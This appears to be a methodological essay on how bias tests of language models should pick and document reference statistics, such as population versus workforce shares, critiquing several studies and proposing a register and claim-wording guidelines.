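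The argument depends mostly on the second decision. When a prompt asks for a CEO in the United States, Zheng and colleagues take the country to identify the society the story represents, and "CEO" to describe only what the character does. On this reading, it matters whether the model includes or excludes the people who live there. Anyone who thinks some residents' identities don't fit the role has to explain why.

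They reject the current workforce as a target for stories. Schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination all shape its make-up, and the statistics can't show which of these influences a story should reflect. A character can also be a convincing CEO without belonging to the group that holds most CEO jobs. They do consider the occupational figures a suitable target for simulating a workforce or reconstructing a historical one.

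If every resident counts equally, each group's target is its share of the population. When each of *N* residents has the same weight *w*, a group of *n* people has a total weight of *nw* out of *Nw*, or *n*/*N*. This calculation doesn't depend on the job, so the target in the United States would be 49.8% women for CEOs, nurses and cleaners alike.

Even so, Zheng and colleagues do not call a model unfair for missing this target. To do so, they would also have to assume that fairness for invented characters means closeness to the best-justified distribution, and that the measured score is a good enough stand-in for that closeness. They can't say that their target is the best because they haven't considered every possible one.

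The first premise is also doubtful. A model could match every population share and still write every Muslim doctor as a villain. It could also match the shares for race and religion separately but never create characters with certain combinations of the two. And because the score counts only outputs with a usable label, two models could get the same score even if one gave most of its characters no stated identity.

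### How the target changes the scores

Zheng and colleagues had six models write 51,840 short texts to see how much the choice matters. Each model wrote 30 texts for every combination of six jobs, 12 places, two formats (story or character description) and two prompts (with or without an instruction to state the character's identity). The main results cover race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and come only from texts written with that instruction.

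They scored each combination of attribute, place, job and format separately and called it a cell. A cell counted only if suitable official figures existed and all six models had produced at least 20 usable labels, which left 228 cells. Then they replaced the population shares with equal shares for every category and scored the same texts again. The scores are Jensen–Shannon divergences, so a lower score means a closer match:

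| Model | Population shares | Equal shares | Change in the overall score | Average change per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.561 | 0.493 | −0.068 | 0.355 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.558 | −0.041 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.508 | 0.462 | −0.046 | 0.279 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.554 | 0.486 | −0.068 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.556 | 0.487 | −0.069 | 0.311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.606 | 0.536 | −0.070 | 0.333 |

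The overall scores fell by 0.07 or less, which makes the choice of target look fairly unimportant. The last column, which ignores whether a change was up or down, shows that the typical cell moved about five times as far or more. Many cells moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. Two invented cells show how this happens:

| Output | Divergence from population shares | Divergence from equal shares | Change |
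|---|---|---|---|
| Every character in Egypt is Muslim | 0.02 | 0.69 | +0.67 |
| Every character in the United States is bisexual | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.35 |

The first output looks nearly perfect against Egypt's population, which is 95% Muslim in these figures, but very skewed against parity, meaning equal shares for seven religious categories. The second looks bad against either target, but less so against parity, where the target is 25% bisexual characters instead of 3%. The two changes average +0.16, or 0.51 ignoring their signs.

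In the experiment, the models were far from both targets, and a claim about a particular place or attribute can depend heavily on which target the tester uses. The experiment can't show which target is right, and Zheng and colleagues present the equal shares only as a sensitivity check. The overall scores also depend on the weight given to each part. Race and ethnicity make up a third of each score but only 28 of the 228 cells. Weighting all cells equally would lower the range of scores from 0.508–0.606 to 0.459–0.542.

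### Why residents?

Zheng and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that a place name identifies whose representation counts. This premise is the weakest step in the argument, and several cases challenge it.

About a fifth of US residents are children, but nobody thinks a fifth of invented CEOs should be. Zheng and colleagues could reply that being a child is a good reason for exclusion from the role, whereas being a woman or a Hindu is not. That seems right, but it means that who counts depends at least sometimes on the role. Once the target covers only adults, someone could propose limiting it to adults of working age, then to people with the relevant training, and each step moves it closer to the workforce. Zheng and colleagues allow such targets but put the burden of proof on whoever proposes them, and their argument doesn't show that nobody could meet it.

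If past injustice counts against using workforce figures, it might also count against using population figures. The small share of Native Americans among US residents is partly the result of war, disease and forced removal, and immigration law has shaped the shares of many other groups. Zheng and colleagues accept that residence is no more neutral than employment, but they argue that residents belong to the society the prompt names, while jobholders are the people who obtained a particular position in it. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means that the history of the workforce can't justify choosing residents on its own. The choice also depends on the premise that a model's output should reflect the members of the society named in the prompt.

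Part of the reason for looking at patterns was that a group's repeated absence may matter. Yet a model that matched the US population exactly would still produce no Pacific Islanders in about 94% of batches of 30 characters. For a group that small, matching population shares would therefore do little to reduce the absence. A minimum level of visibility might address that concern better, but it would need its own justification.

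The premise also depends on the use the tester has declared, which may differ from what the user had in mind. A person who asks for "a nurse in the United States" might want any nurse who could exist, or a typical one. A model that made half its nurses men would be fine under the first reading but misleading under the second, since women hold nearly nine in ten nursing jobs. Researchers could study this by showing people sets of characters and asking which set best answers the request. The survey by Ko and colleagues comes closest, but it asked about something else. Even a clear result would show only what users expect, and a developer might have reasons not to provide it, such as the effect of stereotyped pictures on people's beliefs.

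The premise that a model's output should match the population matters more for some attributes than others. Women and men are nearly equal in number among residents, so the real disagreement is over whether to compare the output with roughly half or with the workforce figure. In India, 79% of the population is Hindu, while parity across seven religious categories would make the Hindu share 14%, so a tester who rejects the premise could reach a completely different result.

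But rejecting it would not make the workforce or equal shares the default target, because each needs its own defence. Zheng and colleagues think the tester should not set a target if nobody can defend one for the use in question. The tester could still report that 77% of the characters were women.

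## When is a reference figure a benchmark, and when only an illustration?

A tester who reports that 77% of a model's invented CEOs were women may also mention that women hold 33.0% of real chief executive jobs. The 33.0% is a benchmark figure if the tester uses it to judge whether the model is biased, or by how much, and an illustrative figure if it gives readers context but no score or verdict depends on it. Authors often state which they intend, but a better check is whether their conclusions would still hold without the figure. If the main finding would not, the figure was a benchmark.

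Some testers would use mixed figures, meaning figures that differ in place, date or definition, only as illustrations. One argument for this is that scores measured against different kinds of references should not be averaged or ranked together. If a model is 2 points from a current national survey on one trait and 30 points from an old foreign survey on another, the average of 16 points does not measure the model's distance from any real population. The other argument is that calling a number "ground truth" hides the choices behind it. A 2025 study shows both problems.

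### A score built from thirteen sources

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to describe a person in 200 words and then fill in a short form with a few fixed options each for social class, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Some prompts stated a group, such as "a Hispanic man", and others gave only a name, such as Juan. The models, all now old, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+.

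The researchers compared the answers with US figures for each gender, racial group and generation. They took these from 13 publications by six organisations: the Pew Research Center, Gallup, the Public Religion Research Institute, the Williams Institute, the Springtide Research Institute and Ipsos. The publications date from 2018 to 2025. A statistical test then checked whether each share in the output differed from its reference share, and the results went into a "deviation bias" score:

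deviation bias = number of significant differences / number of comparisons

| Attribute | Range over the four models, names only | Range over the four models, group stated |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.81–0.92 | 0.69–0.89 |
| Religion | 0.25–0.54 | 0.26–0.43 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.92 for all four | 0.79–0.92 |
| Social class | 0.58–0.94 | 0.86–0.97 |

Some outputs behind these scores were extreme. GPT-4o mini described 499 of 500 people with men's names as liberal, and all 500 with women's names. It described 93% of the people with men's names as gay or bisexual.

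The scores are hard to interpret. Politics looks much worse than religion, but the religion form included several small groups, and a sample of 50 is too small to show that one of them is missing. If 1% of people are Hindu, a perfectly accurate model would produce no Hindus in about 60% of such samples. When the prompt stated the generation, GPT-4o mini made every Baby Boomer Christian and every Millennial unaffiliated, yet its religion score was only 0.29, compared with 0.89 for politics. The men's and women's names had 500 outputs each, so the same shortage of Hindus, one percentage point, did count as bias there.

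Missing data also affected the scores. There was no reference for the politics of Generation Alpha, the youngest group, but its three comparisons stayed in the denominator. This lowered GPT-4o mini's politics score for names from 0.97 (32 out of 33) to 0.889 (32 out of 36). Missing data had the opposite effect on Claude's score. Claude refused every prompt that described someone as White, but the tables still mark its three political shares for White people as significant differences, and its score of 0.861 (31 out of 36) is only possible if they count.

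### Recovering the reference figures

The results tables don't list the reference shares, but a reader can work them out. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues give Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between an output share *p* and a reference share *r*:

h = 2 arcsin √p − 2 arcsin √r

Solving for the reference gives

r = sin²( arcsin √p − h/2 )

For example, GPT-4o mini made 20% of people with Asian names Buddhist, with an h of 0.73, so the reference must have been 1%. Several of the recovered figures look wrong or inconsistent:

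| Group and attribute | Reference shares implied by the tables | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Asian Americans, religion | 1% Buddhist, 6% Jewish | The two are probably swapped |
| Black Americans, politics | 3% conservative, 39% liberal, 27% neutral | They add up to 69% |
| Women, politics | 39% liberal in the main tables, 26% in the appendix | Same outputs, two references |
| Baby Boomers, sexual orientation | 88% heterosexual, 7% LGBTQ | They add up to 95%, although the model's answers add up to 100% |

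When the prompt stated the generation, GPT-4o mini made 49 of 50 Baby Boomers heterosexual. The tables mark this 98% as significantly different from the reference, but not the 2% who were LGBTQ, although both numbers describe the same 50 people. If the reference left out the 5% of Baby Boomers in neither group, its heterosexual share would rise to about 93% and the significant difference would disappear.

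Other mismatches come from the choice of sources. The main source for politics is a Pew report on party affiliation, while the form asked whether the person was liberal, neutral or conservative. Not all Democrats are liberal, and an independent voter can have strong views. For Generation Alpha's religion, the study lists a survey of 13-year-olds as a source. But it defines that generation as people born from 2013 onward, so the oldest were only 12 when the researchers consulted the survey in April 2025.

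The names caused a subtler mismatch. All four models made 72% to 82% of people with "White" names Jewish, against a reference figure of about 3% for White Americans. The researchers had chosen the names most concentrated in one ethnic group among New York City babies, and the "White" names chosen this way may well be common in Orthodox Jewish families. Two of the models often made these characters rabbis, and when the prompt said "White" instead of giving a name, GPT-4o mini made all 50 people Christian. The models may have interpreted the names correctly, in which case White Americans in general are the wrong comparison.

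### The case for keeping a standard

None of these problems overturns the finding that GPT-4o mini made too many men liberal relative to the population. For that, at least 98.9% of American men would have to be liberal. A tester who refused to call this a distortion because Pew had counted Democrats rather than liberals would be failing readers. Every population figure has some mismatch, so a developer could use the same excuse to dismiss any unwelcome result.

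Calling a figure "illustrative" can also make people less careful with it. Authors and reviewers have less reason to check that the shares add up if nothing is supposed to depend on the figure, but readers will still remember the number.

Worse, a headline result can depend on a reference figure that the paper does not endorse as a target. Wang and colleagues state in a footnote that their approach is "purely descriptive" and that matching the real distribution may be undesirable. Yet they call the figures a benchmark in the methods section and ground truth in the appendix, and say that higher scores "indicate greater bias". Their deviation score cannot be calculated without the figures, although their other main score, for stereotypes, can be, because it compares the model's output for one group with its output for another.

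These objections are good reasons to check illustrative figures carefully, but they don't justify the score. A tester can report that GPT-4o mini described almost everyone as liberal, and that no plausible US figure comes close, without combining 36 uneven comparisons into a score of 0.889. Rough reference figures are enough to show large distortions, but precise scores and close rankings need better ones.

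Wang and colleagues judged the real distributions for occupations too difficult to obtain, so they compared the groups with each other and gave no deviation score.

### When the statistic is the right answer

Sometimes a population figure is the benchmark. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know how common things are in the US population. In one of their examples, a 45-year-old woman gives her weight and smoking status and asks how likely she is to have diabetes. An answer that ignored the real rate to treat groups equally would be wrong.

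The researchers built 169 tasks from ten US datasets on subjects such as health, income, education, drug use and arrests. One dataset was the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures on sex and race by occupation. Figures like these can therefore be a benchmark for a question about the workforce but only an illustration for a story about a CEO.

They put the questions in two ways. The indirect version asks, "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and reads off the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". The direct version asks for the probability itself and offers bands such as 0–5%. The score is roughly

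score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the data / baseline's distance from the data)

with a minimum of zero. The baseline is a guess that knows nothing, usually equal shares for every answer. If the true rate were 20% and a model said 35%, it would be half as far off as a guess of 50% and score 50. The scoring also allows for sampling error in the surveys, so a model gets full marks once its answers are statistically indistinguishable from the data.

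The best models with public weights averaged 22 on simpler tasks and 17 on harder ones with the indirect questions, and 41 and 33 with the direct questions. The statistic is clearly the right answer only to the direct questions. If 20% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana, "no" is the best guess about any one of them, and a model that always answers "no" may still be able to give the correct rate. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between having a model answer as many individual people, which it calls emulation, and having it estimate the percentages.

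Even a suitable benchmark figure needs a sensible baseline. On 63 of the harder tasks, always answering with the overall average, which ignores differences between groups, would have scored 46. Plečko and colleagues note that every model they tested would score close to zero if this baseline were the zero point. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar problem with opinion surveys, where models were more accurate than a simple survey average in only 7 of 164 combinations.

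The models in the 2025 test, which included GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, are out of date. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of 79% to 83% of the differences between groups in recent surveys, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. The researchers counted only differences larger than sampling noise, so they didn't penalise a model for missing a difference that might not exist.

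### What a benchmark figure needs

The conditions for a benchmark follow from splitting the measured gap in two. Let *p* be the output share, *r* the published figure and *t* the share the output ought to have. Then

p − r = (p − t) + (t − r)

The tester wants to know *p* − *t*, the model's departure from the standard. The other part, *t* − *r*, is the error in the reference. Now imagine correcting the published figure one step at a time, first to the right place, then to the right period, and so on. The corrections add up to

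t − r = change for place + change for period + change for construct + change for base population + estimation error

The construct is what the figure measures, such as party or ideology, and the base population is the people it covers, such as workers or residents. The corrections for different mismatches can cancel out, so a figure with three mismatches may happen to be closer to the correct value than a figure with one. But a tester who doesn't know the size of the corrections can't rely on that.

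A benchmark figure should cover the same place, period and base population as the output and measure the same thing, and any remaining error should be known. An exact match isn't always necessary. If a tester can show that a mismatch shifts the figure by at most two points, the mismatch can't explain a 30-point gap between the figure and the output.

A benchmark also needs a stated reason why the output should match the figure. Without one, *t* has no value, and *p* − *t* can't be calculated however good the survey is. The reason can come from the task, as with the diabetes question, from an argument about fairness, or from the user. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, fine-tune models towards a distribution that someone has specified. Comparing the output with it is a fair test of whether the fine-tuning worked,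 but not of whether the distribution was a good choice.

The two US studies compare as follows:

| Condition | Wang and colleagues | Plečko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place | US figures, but the prompts name no country | US figures, but the marijuana prompt names no country |
| Period | Publications from 2018 to 2025; no year in the prompt | Mostly data from 2021 to 2023; no year in the marijuana prompt |
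| Construct | Party affiliation stands in for ideology | Questions modelled on those in the surveys |
| Base population | 13-year-olds stand in for Generation Alpha | The group in the question is the group in the data |
| Known error | The test treats each reference as exact | The scoring allows for sampling error |
| Reason to match | The footnote disclaims one | The figure answers the question |

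The second study is much closer to a sound benchmark, though adding "in the United States in 2023" to its prompts would improve it.

### Keeping a register

Testers should write down the details of each figure before they see any results. The best example is the register in Zheng and colleagues' study of invented characters, which lists the source, the people it covers, its categories and the exact shares for every attribute and country scored. Accompanying files give the web address, the retrieval date and how leftover categories were treated. This detail is useful because a single page can hold several candidate figures. Statistics Canada's page on sexual orientation, for instance, has results from a 2024 census test and a 2019–2021 health survey, and the researchers record that they used the health survey.

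An entry for the CEO figure could look like this:

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Figure | 33.0% women |
| Source | US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Current Population Survey |
| Place and period | United States, 2025 average without October |
| Construct | Sex as reported in the survey |
| Base population | Employed people aged 16 and over in the category "chief executives" |
| Matching rule | "CEO" in the prompt counts as "chief executive" |
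| Known error | Sampling error; the missing month |
| Use | Illustrative, unless the user wants to simulate the workforce |

Health researchers have had a similar checklist since 2016, when a working group convened by the World Health Organization published the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER). Its 18 items apply to studies that estimate things like death rates for several countries or years. Authors must define what they are estimating, for whom and for when, and describe each data source, including its year, age range and method of measurement. They must also share the data and code, report the uncertainty and discuss the limitations.

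By that standard, the register falls short because it prints each share to four decimal places without a margin of error, although several come from sample surveys. GATHER has no item on why anything should match the estimate, because nobody expects a country to match the death rate in a report. Bias testers do need to explain why a model's output should match their reference figure. Both are also rules about openness, and even a fully documented figure can be poor.

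### Ranges and refusals

If several sources are defensible, the register should list them all, and the tester should report results for the whole range (the section on errors in the reference gives the formulas). Zheng and colleagues use a single source for each comparison. For sexual orientation in the US, they could have listed Gallup's figure beside the government health survey's.

When no source fits, the tester should not give a score. Zheng and colleagues had 36 possible comparisons, from three main attributes in 12 places, and left 14 unscored. Religion in China was one of these, where the figure depends heavily on how religion is defined. Health researchers usually fill such gaps with a modelled estimate and a wide margin of error. That makes sense when a government needs some number to plan with, but a bias test is seldom as urgent.

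Zheng and colleagues also distinguish three reasons for stopping. A tester may be unable to justify whose representation counts, may be unable to justify how to divide it among groups, or may lack adequate data. A better survey can solve only the lack of data.

Leaving outputs unscored limits what the results cover. The six places with a score for sexual orientation are Brazil and five rich countries with large English-speaking populations, so the average does not cover India or Nigeria. For race in England and Wales, only 2 of 12 combinations of job and format had enough usable labels from all six models to be included, mainly because of Claude. Publishing the unscored outputs lets readers see what the models did in those cases and score them later if a suitable figure appears.

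The scored comparisons aren't entirely uniform either. The figures for sexual orientation run from 2019 in Brazil to 2025 in New Zealand, and Canada's categories differ from the rest. The overall scores average across these differences, so a strict reader could object to them too. The objection is weaker here than with the pooled surveys, because the models were so far from the references that a few years of change would hardly matter, but it still applies to small differences between models.

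### Testing alternatives

A tester should repeat the analysis with every reasonable reference and cut-off, and report what changes. Zheng and colleagues tried three cut-offs for how close a result had to be to the reference to pass. When they replaced population shares with equal shares, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the weighted comparisons switched between passing and failing, depending on the model and the cut-off.

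Sometimes the choice of reference figure barely matters. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested how well models predict Americans' survey answers, and ran their main analysis with and without the weights that make the sample resemble the population. The weighted and unweighted survey answers differed far less from each other than from any model's predictions, and the main findings held with both.

Zheng and colleagues also show how to use an illustrative figure well. In an appendix, they compare American characters in six jobs with the current workforce. GPT-5.6's average divergence was 0.28 from the resident population and 0.32 from the workforce, but the scores for individual jobs moved by 0.17 on average. An all-female set of nurses is much closer to the workforce than to the resident population, while an all-female set of engineers is much farther away. The researchers call this comparison descriptive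 and leave it out of their main scores.

### Wording the claim

Each stronger claim requires more from the figure:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "45% of the CEOs were women" | A large enough sample and reliable labels |
| "That is 12 points above the US workforce figure for 2025" | A fully described reference figure |
| "The model produces more female CEOs than the US workforce has" | A reference range that lies entirely below the output, after allowing for sampling error |
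| "The model produces too many female CEOs" | All of the above, and a reason why the output should match the workforce |

Some readers will take "overrepresents" as the third claim and others as the fourth. Naming the comparison avoids the ambiguity, as in "overrepresents women relative to current chief executives".

The next table applies the procedure to four prompts, each with one kind of mismatch. The output percentages are invented, and each assumes 1,000 responses, which gives a margin of error of at most about three points. The reference figures are real, though the one for politics is the share recovered from the pooled-survey study.

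| Mismatch | Prompt | Invented output | Reference figures | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | "Create a teacher and state their religion" | 70% Christian | Residents: 4.8% in Egypt, 64.0% in the US, 80.7% in Brazil, 85.3% in South Africa | The share is above that of US residents and below that of Brazilian residents |
| Period | "Create a doctor in Luxembourg today" | 60% women | 36% in 2017 | The share is well above the 2017 figure and very probably above today's |
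| Construct | "Describe an American man and say whether he is liberal, neutral or conservative" | 40% liberal | About 26% of men are Democrats | 40% of the men were liberal |
| Base population | "Create a CEO in the United States" | 20% women | 33.0% of chief executives, 49.8% of residents | The share is below that of both chief executives and residents |

For the teachers, the figures can only be illustrations, because the model's share of Christians lies within their range and is too high for some countries and too low for others. An output of 95% would have supported a stronger claim, since it exceeds the Christian share in all 11 places for which Zheng and colleagues have figures. Adding "in Brazil" to the prompt would specify the place, and the tester could then report that the output is about 11 percentage points below the Christian share of Brazilian residents.

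The Luxembourg claim depends on an assumption about how fast women's share has risen, which the tester should state. Even at three times the OECD's average pace for 1990 to 2015, the share would have reached only about 55% by 2026. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly safe, but reporting it as "24 points" would be false precision.

The political statistic shouldn't be part of a score, because it counts Democrats rather than liberals, and a more precise count wouldn't fix that. A tester could mention it with a warning, but it would probably mislead more readers than it helped. The tester could instead change the prompt to ask for the man's party, or find a survey that asks people to describe their own ideology.

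In the CEO example, the tester can report that women are scarce without deciding which population is the right comparison, but must decide before calling the model biased. If a user wants to simulate today's chief executives, the target is 33.0%, and the output falls 13 percentage points short. If the user wants stories in which every resident has an equal chance of appearing as the CEO, the shortfall is almost 30 points.
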